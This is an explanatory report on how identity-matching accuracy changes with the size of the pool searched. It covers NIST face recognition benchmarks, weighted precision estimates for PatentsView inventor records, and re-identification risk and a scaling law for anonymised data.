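Face recognition has improved rapidly since MegaFace. In NIST's tests, 4% of searches failed to return the matching face in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, according to Machine Design, an engineering magazine. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that an algorithm from the French company Idemia had matched 99.88% of mugshots in a pool of 12 million, a miss rate of 0.12%. *Benchmark Scores vs. Real-World Results*, on the blog of the vendor CaraComp, gives a more recent miss rate of 0.07% for 12 million records, but it is a weak source.

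The trend continued in 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one among 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors in matching visa photos to border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The same month, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between leading algorithms are narrowing.

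Weaker algorithms miss many more people. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* reports that in March 2023, with 1.6 million people in the pool and border photos taken at least ten years apart, the best algorithm missed 1.23% and one from Neurotechnology missed 6.82%. Yet Neurotechnology ranked in the top 4% of entries for matching frontal mugshots to side views, so a buyer can't assume that an algorithm that does well on one kind of photo will do well on another.

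In October 2026, NIST set a minimum verification accuracy for new entrants (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). This saves effort, but the published results may soon include fewer weak algorithms, so readers will learn less from them about the worst software on the market.

### When a larger pool costs little

The low miss rates limit how much the size of the pool can have mattered. If an algorithm misses 0.12% of people among 12 million, going from ten people to 12 million can have raised its miss rate by at most 0.12 percentage points, because the rate in the small pool can't have been below zero. That is an average of at most 0.02 points for each tenfold increase. FaceNet's accuracy fell by more than 24 points between ten distractors and a million, or about five points per tenfold increase. For an algorithm with a miss rate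 of 6.82%, the limit is much looser, and pool size could account for a good part of the errors.

Some of the improvement came from better algorithms, and the gap between MegaFace and the mugshot test is partly due to the mugshots being better photos. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues note that a 2010 NIST evaluation found about 90% accuracy among 1.6 million people, using controlled images such as mugshots and visa photos. Those older algorithms outperformed the systems of 2015 in a larger pool because their photos were easier. When photos are harder, accuracy can fall even in a small pool. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) started with a surveillance benchmark of only 202 people and added between 1,000 and 10,000 strangers. Accuracy clearly declined, even though the final pool was about a thousandth of the size of NIST's largest.

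Adding strangers raises only the best score among the wrong candidates, so the loss of accuracy depends on how far ahead the true match starts. With two good portraits and a strong algorithm, the true match usually scores well above even the most similar of 12 million strangers. If the image is blurred, the true match scores lower, and a few thousand strangers may be enough for one to overtake it. Two Facebook users with exactly the same name get the same score from a name-based matcher, so even a very good one can't tell them apart.

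How much a small test inflates accuracy therefore varies. Neither the fall in recall from over 90% to 19% in the Twitter–Facebook study nor the tiny loss on mugshots is a reliable estimate of the loss for other matchers.

### Poor photos, relatives and demographic groups

Grother says that a face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database in a photo that isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Grother adds caveats about twins, obstructed faces, deliberate attacks, demographic differences and the details of each application. So many exceptions make the claim nearly true by definition, but they show where the remaining errors come from.

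To illustrate what today's algorithms can handle, Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a pool with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They found it using photos that included a full side view and a driving-licence picture from 2021. A few photos still caused trouble. With one, the portrait didn't appear among the top 50 candidates, and with another, only one algorithm found it, in 15th place. Because all the photos are of one man, the test shows what is possible but not how often searches succeed.

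Ageing between photos reduces accuracy most for children. In a pool of 1.6 million, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males who were enrolled in their early teens and searched for ten years later. Results were best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60.

Low image quality can also cause false matches. Grother shows that an image of 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score when compared with a photo of someone else. A threshold chosen on good portraits may therefore let through more false matches than expected when an operator searches with a poor image.

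Even 12 million people can be too few because of identical twins. Grother estimates that they make up about 0.7% of people in the United States, roughly ten times the lowest miss rate reported for the mugshot test. A random pool of 12 million Americans would contain a given person's twin less than 4% of the time, whereas a pool of the whole country would contain nearly every living twin. The test therefore leaves out most of the closest look-alikes that a national system would face. Klare suggests that algorithms may never tell identical twins apart, and that other records about a person are a better way to do it.

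Error rates also differ between demographic groups. Grother reports that an Innovatrics algorithm, comparing different men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold, falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550. Differences can be even larger in searches. With a threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.2%, one algorithm returned a false match for about one in 16 East Asian women, compared with one in 1,300 Eastern European men. An average across groups would hide these differences. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such differences persisted in the latest verification results.

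### Operators who review candidate lists

Police often use face search without a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, and an officer decides whether any of them is the suspect. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate on the list is wrong. Grother says the algorithm has a false alarm rate of 100% in this setting, so preventing a false match is entirely up to the officer.

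People are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. Grother cites a 2018 study in which leading algorithms did this more accurately than most human participants, including trained examiners. Argueta and colleagues explain that the size of the pool determines how closely the top wrong candidates resemble the person in the query, so a larger pool makes the reviewer's task harder. An excellent algorithm doesn't remove this problem, because its wrong candidates are the most convincing look-alikes among millions.

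Mistakes at this stage have led to wrongful arrests. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software falsely matched him to a low-quality surveillance image. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom police identified from a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face and arrested without corroborating evidence. NIST's miss rates for good mugshots are a poor guide to the accuracy of a search with a photo like that.

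### Do the scores predict performance in the field?

In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Oxford researchers Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue that high benchmark scores are not reliable evidence that face recognition works well in practice. They contrast benchmark scores of up to 99.95% with an independent review of live face recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police. The reviewers could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct.

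Even a very good algorithm can produce a result like that. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 passers-by, of whom ten are on a watchlist, and the system has a false positive rate of 0.3%. It will wrongly flag about 30 people. Even if it catches all ten people on the list, only about a quarter of its matches will be right. If half the passers-by were on the list, the same error rates would make more than 99% of its matches right. An operator can work this out from NIST's two error rates, but not from a headline accuracy of 99.95%.

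Canmetin and colleagues also object that the NIST pool is too small, since some systems search hundreds of millions of faces. They expect accuracy to fall much further at that scale, based on their research into forecasting performance in large populations. But the mugshot results make a collapse in accuracy unlikely for good photos.

No one has yet measured how many errors twins and other relatives would add in a pool of that size. The objection is much stronger for surveillance images, because accuracy on those already falls when testers add a few thousand strangers.

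Their complaint about image quality is harder to answer. Only 14% of the NIST images they discuss come from less controlled settings, and those were taken by webcams at service desks, not by street cameras in the rain. The ACLU of Florida warns lawmakers that a rule requiring a certain test score could hide deeper problems with the technology.

Defenders of the benchmarks reply that the tests measure algorithms and shouldn't be read as approval of a whole system. Grother's talk lists certification among the things NIST's tests do not provide. Klare goes further, arguing that the trade-off between the two kinds of verification error carries over to nearly every use. That is plausible for ranking algorithms, but it can't supply the error rate for a particular camera, watchlist and operator. Newer algorithms cope better with bad images. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits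 of image quality scores*, reports on tests by NIST and two other agencies in which a poor quality score did not always predict a failed match.

Tests in real settings can fill some of the gap. The Policing Project compares the stages of testing to those for a race car. Engineers check the engine, a driver tries the car on a track, and then the car races. NIST's test corresponds to the engine check. For the last stage, the National Physical Laboratory (2023) evaluated live and retrospective face recognition under operational conditions for two British police forces. Canmetin and colleagues point out that the test group had too few people aged 12 to 18 and no younger children, although police have stopped schoolchildren after live face recognition alerts. Klare, who is far more optimistic about the technology, also wants NIST to add a continuing test on uncontrolled images, where he thinks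 algorithms are still improving fastest.

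## Patent inventors: estimating full-database accuracy from a labelled sample

Researchers use PatentsView, the public data service of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), to follow inventors across patents and years. US patents carry no ID numbers for inventors, and names can't replace them because an inventor's name may be spelled several ways or shared with other inventors. A program therefore compares names, locations, co-inventors, employers and patent topics, and sorts millions of inventor mentions into clusters, each meant to hold one person's patents. NIST can score a face search because it knows who is in each photo, but PatentsView has no equivalent answer key for its clusters.

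Entity resolution is the statisticians' term for identity matching within a single database, where every record is both a query and a candidate. Researchers had labelled a few groups of inventors by hand, and PatentsView's precision and recall looked nearly perfect on these benchmarks. But the data team at the American Institutes for Research, which maintained the service with the patent office, saw lower accuracy in practice. In *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, Binette, York and colleagues (2022) traced the discrepancy to the way testers score benchmarks, and showed how to estimate precision for the whole database from 100 labelled inventors.

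### How a benchmark hides wrong links

The program links two records when it puts them in the same cluster. Pairwise precision is the share of linked pairs that belong to the same person. Pairwise recall is the share of all pairs belonging to the same person that the program links.

Suppose the program puts ten records in a cluster. Five belong to an inventor in the benchmark, and the other five belong to five different people who aren't in it. A tester who scores only the benchmark's records sees only that inventor's five. They form ten pairs, all correct, so precision appears to be 100%. The full cluster has 45 pairs, and only those ten are correct, so its precision is 22%.

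The 35 wrong links disappear because each involves at least one person outside the benchmark. A correct link shows up if one person is in the benchmark, but a wrong link shows up only if two people are. If the benchmark holds a random share *s* of all people, it keeps about *s* of the correct links and only about *s*² of the wrong ones. With a true precision of *P*, the apparent precision is therefore roughly

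*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*)

For a program that is right half the time and a benchmark with 1% of the people, this comes to 99%. The smaller the benchmark, the closer the score gets to 100%, however bad the program is. Recall doesn't have this problem, because both records in a true pair belong to the same person, so a benchmark that includes that person includes both records.

Binette and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 10,000 synthetic records for which they knew every true match. They used a deliberately crude program that linked two records if, for example, the first name, last name and birth year agreed. Its true precision across all the records was 52%. They then drew 200 records at random, gathered every record belonging to the same people, and measured the program's precision on those records alone. Over 5,000 repetitions, the measured precision was usually 100% and never below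 80%.

### Sampling whole people and weighting them

The remedy is to label only a few people but to check each of them against the entire database.

The tester picks inventor mentions at random and takes the person behind each one, so a person's chance of selection is proportional to their number of patents. A reviewer then finds all of each selected person's records by removing other people's records from the predicted cluster and searching the database for records that the program left out.

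For each sampled inventor *i*, the tester counts the correct links among the inventor's own records, *a*ᵢ, and the wrong links from those records to anyone else's, *b*ᵢ. The reviewer doesn't have to work out whose the other records are, only that they aren't this inventor's. With *p*ᵢ for the inventor's chance of selection, the estimate is

precision ≈ Σ (*a*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) / Σ ((*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ/2) / *p*ᵢ)

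Each wrong link counts half because it joins two people and could enter the sample through either of them. Dividing by *p*ᵢ stops prolific inventors from counting too heavily just because they are more likely to be drawn. Only the relative sizes of the *p*ᵢ matter, so the tester doesn't need to know how many inventors there are.

In the cluster of ten records, the counts are as follows.

| Person | Records | Correct links (*a*) | Wrong links (*b*) | *a* + *b*/2 |
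|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor with five records | 5 | 10 | 25 | 22.5 |
| Each of the other five people | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

Ten random draws from this cluster would pick the first inventor five times on average and each of the others once. If the tester divides each person's counts by that person's number of records, the correct links total 10 and the last column totals 45, which gives the true 22%. Without this weighting, the totals would be 50 and 135, and the estimate would be 37%.

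A sample still leaves random error, which the tester can estimate from how much the sampled inventors differ. Write *x*ᵢ for an inventor's term in the top sum, *y*ᵢ for the term in the bottom sum, and *x̄* and *ȳ* for their averages over *n* inventors. The squared standard error is then approximately

precision² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ (*x*ᵢ/*x̄* − *y*ᵢ/*ȳ*)²

The full method also adjusts the estimate slightly, because a ratio of two averages is a little biased in small samples.

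To test the formula, Binette and colleagues treated PatentsView's existing clusters as the truth and moved some records to the wrong clusters at random. Benchmark-only scoring overstated precision by 10 to 37 percentage points, depending on how many records they had moved. Labelling 400 inventors instead of 100 did not reduce this error. Averaged over samples, the weighted estimate was off by less than half a point, though a single sample was typically off by 4 to 6 points with 100 inventors and 2 to 3 points with 400.

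An estimate can be nearly unbiased and still be too imprecise to be useful. The researchers also tried a more general formula that estimates the number of correct links and divides it by the known total of predicted links. It was nearly unbiased too, but with 100 inventors its typical error was as high as 29 points, and it sometimes gave a precision above 100%. The ratio has smaller errors because drawing an unusually prolific inventor raises both of its sums.

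### PatentsView's corrected scores

The real test used a sample of 100 inventors named on US patents granted from 1976 to 2021. Two AIR staff members independently searched for all of each inventor's patents. The researchers also applied their formulas to two older benchmarks.

| Labelled inventors | Precision (standard error) | Recall (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sampled inventors, first reviewer | 88% (3.4) | 95% (1.1) |
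| 100 sampled inventors, second reviewer | 87% (3.6) | 96% (1.0) |
| 6,023 Israeli inventors | 79% | 94% |
| 95 US inventors | 91% (2.7) | 91% (5.0) |

A precision of 88% means about one link in eight is wrong. With a standard error of 3.4 points, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 81% to 95%, still far below the near-perfect benchmark scores.

The older benchmarks are harder to interpret because nobody recorded each inventor's chance of selection. The 95 US inventors came from a collection of CVs, and the researchers had to assume that every inventor was equally likely to be in it. They treated the Israeli inventors as a single block, so the Israeli row has no standard errors.

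Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*, extended the sample to 400 inventors and scored 18 PatentsView releases from 2017 to 2023. Recall was generally higher than precision. This surprised the team, because PatentsView had aimed for higher precision, preferring to miss a link rather than make a wrong one. Benchmark scores could not have revealed the problem, because precision on the benchmarks is near 100% whatever the program does.

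### Did the rankings change?

Benchmark scoring can rank programs in the wrong order because it inflates some programs' precision more than others'. It misses mistakes by programs that merge different people, which raises their precision, but it does not raise the precision of programs that split one person's records into several clusters.

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, showed the result with 400 face photos of 40 people. One program sorted the photos into 60 clusters, so it had to split some people. The other used 30 clusters, so it had to merge some. The researchers compared them by F-score, an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. On all 400 photos, the splitting program won by 0.87 to 0.73. On benchmarks of ten randomly chosen people, the merging program's average score rose to 0.90 while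 the other's stayed at 0.87, and the worse program came out ahead 66% of the time. (The paper attributes the 0.87 to the program with 30 clusters. This must be a slip, because 30 clusters for 40 people with ten photos each can't score above about 0.84.)

Wrong links were rarer in the benchmarks because there were fewer chances to make them. There are about 43 non-matching pairs of photos for every matching pair among all 40 people, compared with ten for every matching pair among ten people.

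There is less evidence for real inventor programs. In *PatentsView-Evaluation*, Binette, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) write that benchmark scoring reverses the rankings of competing algorithms "in many cases", citing the 2022 paper. That paper explains how a reversal can happen, but it scores only one inventor program, PatentsView's own. The face experiment shows that reversals can be frequent, but not how often they have misled anyone choosing between inventor programs.

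### Concentrating the labels on likely matches

A tester can label pairs of records instead of whole people. Random pairs are a poor choice because almost none of them match. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) calculates how many labels they would require. If a share *ε* of all pairs match, estimating a recall of *R* with a standard error of *w* takes about *R*(1 − *R*) / (*w*²*ε*) labels. For a recall of 90%, a standard error of 2.5 points and one match per million pairs, a tester would have to label 144 million pairs.

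Their earlier method, OASIS, directs the labelling to more informative pairs. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, start with the similarity score that the matcher gives each pair and sort the pairs into groups with similar scores, usually 30 to 60 of them. The scores also supply a first guess at the share of true matches in each group. OASIS then repeats three steps:

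1. It chooses a group, favouring those where another label should reduce the uncertainty most, and draws a random pair from it.
2. A person labels the pair as a match or not.
3. It updates the estimated share of matches in that group and the overall estimate of accuracy.

Each label's weight is the pair's chance of selection under plain random sampling divided by its actual chance. If a group holds 1% of all pairs but receives half the labels, each of its labels counts for 0.02. Precision is the weighted number of linked pairs that match, divided by the weighted number of linked pairs. Recall is the same numerator divided by the weighted number of matching pairs.

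Every pair must have some chance of being selected. If OASIS never sampled from a group that seemed to contain no matches, it would never find the matches the program had missed there, and weighting can't correct for pairs that can't be drawn. In the experiments, it therefore drew from the whole pool one time in 1,000. Marchant and Rubinstein warn that filtering the pairs with a search tool adds a hidden bias for the same reason. The name search that Goga and colleagues used to collect look-alikes has this problem too.

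In tests on product listings, restaurant guides and academic citations with known answers, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods for an equally accurate estimate when there were about 3,000 non-matches for every match. It had no advantage on a set of tweets with equal numbers of each class. The 2020 version handles more measures of accuracy, and matched or beat other methods in all but one of seven tests.

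OASIS suits a tester who wants to score one matcher with few labels, but it picks pairs according to that matcher's scores, so the labels may be a poor basis for judging another. Labelling all of a person's records instead produces a benchmark that testers can reuse for other matchers. Binette and colleagues point out that finding all ten of one person's records in a database with a million other records yields 45 matching pairs and ten million non-matching ones.

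### When weighting fails

Rare, very large clusters can distort the estimate. An inventor with 300 patents has 44,850 pairs of records, the same number as 14,950 inventors with three patents each have combined. If a tester draws inventors with equal probability, a small sample will usually miss the most prolific ones and, with them, a large share of the errors. In the 2024 simulations on PatentsView data, this made precision estimates unreliable. Drawing inventors with probability proportional to their number of patents largely solved the problem, although according to the 2022 paper, estimates can still degrade when cluster sizes are extremely uneven.

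OASIS has a similar weakness. In the published set-up, a match found in a huge group of pairs that seemed very unlikely to match can carry a weight of up to 1,000, so a single surprising or mistaken label can change the estimate a lot.

Small samples can also make a good program look perfect. If none of the sampled inventors has a wrong link, the formula gives a precision of 100% with a standard error of zero. Binette and colleagues saw this happen with recall. In a simulation with 200 sampled people, the nominal 95% ranges contained the true value well under 95% of the time. The ranges contained it at least 90% of the time with 400 people, and close to 95% of the time with 800.

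A larger sample doesn't correct wrong labels. The AIR reviewers started from PatentsView's own clusters and changed them only where they found an error, so the accuracy estimates are probably somewhat too high. The close agreement between the two reviewers is little reassurance, because both started from the same clusters. Binette and Reiter later acknowledged that the study had measured how far PatentsView's clusters differed from a corrected version of them. This is good enough for finding obvious mistakes, but it could be unfair to a rival program. If the rival correctly links two records that both PatentsView and the reviewers missed, the test counts the link as an error. The 2022 paper suggests asking inventors to check the labels.

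A tester can also repeat the original mistake when comparing groups of people. If they measure accuracy for inventors of one ethnicity by scoring only those inventors' records, they again delete every wrong link to someone outside the group. The tester should instead select the people in the group and count all their links, including those to outsiders. With this method, Binette and colleagues estimated a gap of about five points in F-score between inventors whose names suggested Asian or Pacific Islander origins and other inventors, though with considerable uncertainty.

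Even perfect labels measure accuracy only for the database the reviewers searched. The 400 labelled inventors include no patents after 2022, while USPTO's *PatentsView releases Q4 2025 data update* (2026) extends the data to the end of 2025. The number of possible wrong links grows with the square of the number of records, so precision can fall as the database grows, even if the program stays the same. The weighted estimate can't predict how far it will fall, and the 2024 paper leaves that problem to future work.

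## Location, shopping and census records: forecasting large populations from small tests

Researchers who study anonymised data face the same forecasting problem. They can show that a few known facts match only one record in a dataset, but the same facts might match several people in the whole country. A long argument over this problem led to better estimates of how many people are unique in the whole population and, in 2025, to a formula that forecasts a matcher's accuracy in a large pool from its accuracy in smaller ones.

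### Four purchases

In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people in an unnamed country. The records gave the shop, day and price of each purchase, but no names or account numbers. The researchers drew a few of a customer's purchases at random and checked whether anyone else in the data had been to the same shops on the same days.

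Their example is a man called Scott, who went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one customer in the data did both, anyone who knows these two facts about Scott can find his record and read the rest of his purchases. Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of customers. Making the data less precise helped only against someone who knew about few of a customer's purchases. When the researchers grouped the shops into clusters of 350, the dates into 15-day periods and the prices into broad bands, four purchases singled out fewer than 15% of customers, but ten still singled out more than 80%.

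De Montjoye had already found the same pattern in phone records. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) reports that in that 2013 study, four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million.

### Unique in the sample or unique in the country

The 1.1 million card users were probably only part of the country's population, and a person who is unique among them may not be unique in the whole country. *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018), a comment first printed in *Science* in 2016, argues that the 90% is therefore probably too high.

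An extreme case shows how large the error could be. Suppose that everyone in a country of 22 million has exactly two doubles who made the same purchases, so nobody is unique. A random sample of 1.1 million people has only a 5% chance of including any given double. The chance that neither of a sampled person's doubles is also in the sample is therefore 0.95², or about 90%. About 90% of the sample would appear unique, the same share that de Montjoye's team reported.

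Sánchez and colleagues also object that a unique record has no name on it, so to identify the person an attacker must link it to a source that has names, such as an electoral roll. Luk Arbuckle, a data scientist who had worked for the company Privacy Analytics, makes a similar point in *Let's be reasonable about data privacy* (2015). To find Scott, an attacker would have to know, perhaps three months later, that he had paid by card, and where and on which days. De Montjoye's team did not put names to the records or have an independent party verify such matches.

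Sánchez and colleagues wanted data on a complete population for their own test, so they used nearly four million records of patients discharged from Californian hospitals in 2009. An attacker who knew nine facts about each patient, including age, postcode, hospital and length of stay, could single out 75% of the records.

The 75% figure may be too high. The state had already hidden some details of unusual patients, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values, as they explain in *Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"* (2015). Random values tend to create odd combinations. The data are also complete only for people who went to hospital, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the target was a patient has to consider everyone in California.

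Still, the test suggests that most records can be unique even in a complete population. Sánchez and colleagues accept this, and their main conclusion is that publishers should blur data more carefully. They recommend *k*-anonymity, which makes every record identical to at least *k* − 1 others on the facts an attacker might know. In *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, de Montjoye and Pentland (2016) answered that modern datasets hold many more details about each person than the hospital data did, and that methods like *k*-anonymity fail on them.

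### Estimating uniqueness from 1% of the records

A sample contains evidence about how rare a person's details are, although it can't prove that the person is unique in the population. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) uses this evidence to calculate the chance that a particular match is right.

Their method first estimates how common each value of each attribute is, such as each postcode or year of birth. It then measures how strongly each pair of attributes goes together and combines everything into one model of the population with a Gaussian copula, a standard tool for joining separate distributions. The model gives the probability *p* that a random person has exactly the target's combination of details. In a population of *n* people, the chance that nobody else has it is

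(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

The best-known case of re-identification dates from 1997, when Latanya Sweeney used the postcode, date of birth and sex of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, to find his medical records. The model gives a 58% chance that Weld was the only person with those details, and a 77% chance that the match was right. The second figure is higher because Sweeney might have picked the right person even if someone else shared those details. If the records had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

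The 77% figure partly supports the critics, since the most famous match in the field had nearly a one in four chance of being wrong on these three facts alone. But it also shows that an attacker can work out when to trust a match, so an incomplete dataset protects people much less than its publisher might claim.

The researchers tested the method on 210 populations made from census and survey data, the largest with nearly nine million people. From 1% of the records, the model estimated the share of people who were unique to within about four percentage points on average. When it put a person's chance of being unique above 95%, it was wrong 6.7% of the time. A well-calibrated model would have been wrong less than 5% of the time, so this one was slightly overconfident.

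The paper is best known for claiming that 15 demographic attributes would identify 99.98% of Americans. The calculation behind that claim covers only Massachusetts, a state of several million people.

*Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* (2022) takes a related approach. It builds an artificial population from the sample, draws an artificial sample from that population and calculates how often a match between the two would be correct. Both methods need access to the records, which must be tables with a fixed set of attributes, so neither would work for faces or lists of places visited.

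### Phone locations on the scale of a country

Farzanehfar's team measured how the size of a location dataset affects the share of people who can be singled out from a few known points. They drew random groups of increasing size from three months of phone records for a million people. Each point was the hour of a call or text and the antenna that carried it. Three points singled out 98% of people in a group of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. With a million people, two points singled out 69% and four singled out 98%.

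To estimate uniqueness beyond a million people, the researchers extended the curve as a straight line, using its slope at a million. Adding people can only reduce the share who are unique, and each addition reduces it by less than the one before, so the line stays below the true curve and gives a minimum. With four points, at least 73% of people would be unique in a dataset of 20 million and at least 22% in one of 60 million. With five points, the minimum at 60 million is 87%. The proof assumes that people's movements are independent and that the larger dataset comes from the same population as the smaller one.

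The paper's headline figure, that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people, is less certain. It comes from a model that generates realistic movements from a few statistics, such as how active people are at each hour and how often they visit their favourite places. The model estimates 99% for 20 million people, higher than the 98% measured for one million. That is impossible if uniqueness can only fall as the population grows. The error is small, but when the researchers varied the statistics, the estimate for 20 million people ranged from 43% to 100%, with an average of 88%.

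Khaled El Emam, another critic of the card study, had estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of around 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues show that his method always gives the lowest possible answer, because it assumes that every person is either unique or has exactly one double. In their own data, two points singled out 86% of a group of 200,000 drawn from a full million. If 30% of the million were unique, each of the other 70% would have an 80% chance that their double was left out of the group, and 30% plus 80% of 70% is 86%. El Emam's method therefore implies that 30% of the million are unique, but the measured figure was about 70%.

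The sample figures for location data were therefore too high, but by much less than the critics feared. The known points still came from the dataset itself, which was the critics' other objection. Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, made the task more realistic by using records from different weeks. A program learned each person's habits from ten weeks of phone records, then tried to recognise people from the following five weeks. It picked the right person out of half a million 79% of the time. Both sets of records still came from the same phone network. For ethical, legal and contractual reasons, the researchers did not try to match people to social media posts or other outside sources.

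### The correctness formula

Each of these results concerns only one kind of data. In January 2025, Rocher and colleagues proposed a general rule, which they call a scaling law, for how accuracy falls as the pool grows.

The measure of accuracy is correctness, written κ(*n*), which is the share of people a matcher identifies correctly in a pool of *n*. The test is closed-set, and the matcher must always name someone. If several people fit equally well, it picks one at random.

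Suppose the matcher uses a fixed set of facts, such as age, sex and postcode. These facts divide the population into groups whose members share all of them. In a group of four, each person has a one in four chance of being named correctly, so the expected number of correct answers is 4 × ¼, or one. The expected number is also one for a group of any other size. Correctness is therefore the number of groups in the pool divided by the number of people.

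Write π_*i* for the share of the population that belongs to group *i*. (This is a different quantity from the match prior π.) A pool of *n* random people includes nobody from the group with probability (1 − π_*i*)^*n*, so the expected correctness is

κ(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − π_*i*)^*n*] / *n*

where the sum runs over all groups.

If there are 1,000 equally common groups, each π_*i* is 0.001. A pool of 100 people contains about 95 different groups, so correctness is 0.95. A pool of 1,000 contains about 632, so correctness is 0.63. A pool of 10,000 contains practically every group, so correctness is 1,000 divided by 10,000, or 0.10. Larger pools can't add new groups, so correctness then falls tenfold each time the pool grows tenfold.

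Populations with unequal groups behave very differently. Suppose half the people belong to 100 equally common groups and the other half are unique, no matter how large the pool is.

| People in the pool | 1,000 equal groups | Half in 100 groups, half one of a kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The two matchers would look similar in a test of 1,000 people, but in a large pool one is almost useless and the other still identifies half the population. The difference comes from the rare groups, which are hard to study in a small test because most people look unique there anyway.

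### Entropy and tail complexity

Nobody can list the size of every group in a large population, and a face matcher has no exact groups. Rocher and colleagues therefore describe the groups with two numbers.

Entropy, written *h*, measures the average information the known facts carry, in bits. For equally common groups, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so 1,000 groups have an entropy of about 10 bits. An entropy of 33 bits is not enough to identify everyone on Earth, contrary to a popular rule based on the fact that 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Even if those 8.6 billion groups were equally common, chance would put many people in the same ones, and the formula gives a correctness of only about 0.67 for 7.53 billion people.

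Tail complexity (γ) describes how much of the population belongs to rare groups. It is −1 when all groups are equally common, 0 when group sizes shrink quickly from common to rare, and 1 when there is a long tail of very rare groups. At 40 bits of entropy and 7.53 billion people, correctness is 99% if γ is 0 but 45% if γ is 1. A long tail spreads the same average amount of information less evenly, and many people end up in large groups.

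The link between these numbers and the curve is the Pitman–Yor process, a standard statistical model of how items fall into groups. Imagine people entering the pool one at a time. Each newcomer either joins an existing group, usually a large one, or starts a new group. Two parameters, *d* and α, control how often new groups start, and the expected correctness is

κ(*n*) = (1/(*nd*)) × [Γ(1 + α)Γ(*n* + *d* + α) / (Γ(*d* + α)Γ(*n* + α)) − α]

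where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. In large pools, this is roughly proportional to *n*^(*d* − 1). If *d* is 0.9, each tenfold increase in the pool leaves about 79% of the previous correctness. If *d* is 0.5, it leaves about 32%. Rocher and colleagues convert *d* and α into *h* and γ because those are easier to interpret. In their version, γ is the share of the entropy that comes from *d*.

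To make a forecast, a tester measures correctness in pools of at least two sizes. A computer then searches for the values of *h* and γ whose curve best fits the measurements, giving more weight to larger pools because those measurements are more reliable. The tester reads the forecast off the curve at the required pool size.

In the paper's example, a matcher has a correctness of 0.99 among 100 people and 0.80 among 1,000, which implies about 0.21 among 10,000. The first tenfold increase lowers correctness modestly, but the second removes most of it. The 0.99 should be slightly lower. Each added person reduces correctness by less than the one before, so a matcher that scores 0.80 among 1,000 can't score above 0.98 among 100. About 2,155 equally common groups would give 0.98, 0.80 and 0.21.

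### How good the forecasts are

Rocher and colleagues tested the law on 476 curves that show how correctness falls with pool size. Four hundred come from exact matching on fixed facts, such as census answers or browser settings, and 150 of these use artificial data. Another 18 come from what the paper calls sparse matching, which matches people on a few items from a long list, such as some of the apps on their phones. The other 58 come from machine-learned matchers that recognise faces, movements, contacts or writing style. For each curve, the researchers hid the results for larger pools and tried to forecast them.

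The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily).

| How far the forecast reached | Exact | Sparse | Machine-learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the largest test | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| 20 times | 6.7 | 5.6 | 13.4 |
| 100 times | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 times | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 |

The error of 5.1 points that the paper's summary gives for pools ten times larger applies only to exact matching, although the summary presents it as applying to all 476 curves. The tenfold comparison used 440 curves, because the researchers left out those on which the small test had a correctness above 99% or below 1%. Across all 440, the error is about 6 points, and for machine-learned matchers it is twice the figure in the summary.

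The larger error for machine-learned matchers is unsurprising, because the mathematics covers only people with fixed facts that either agree or don't, whereas two photos of the same face always differ a little. Rocher and colleagues say they have no theoretical guarantee for these matchers and rely on the law fitting in practice. Even when fitted to the complete curve, the law had an error of 6 points for machine-learned matchers, compared with 1.3 for exact matching.

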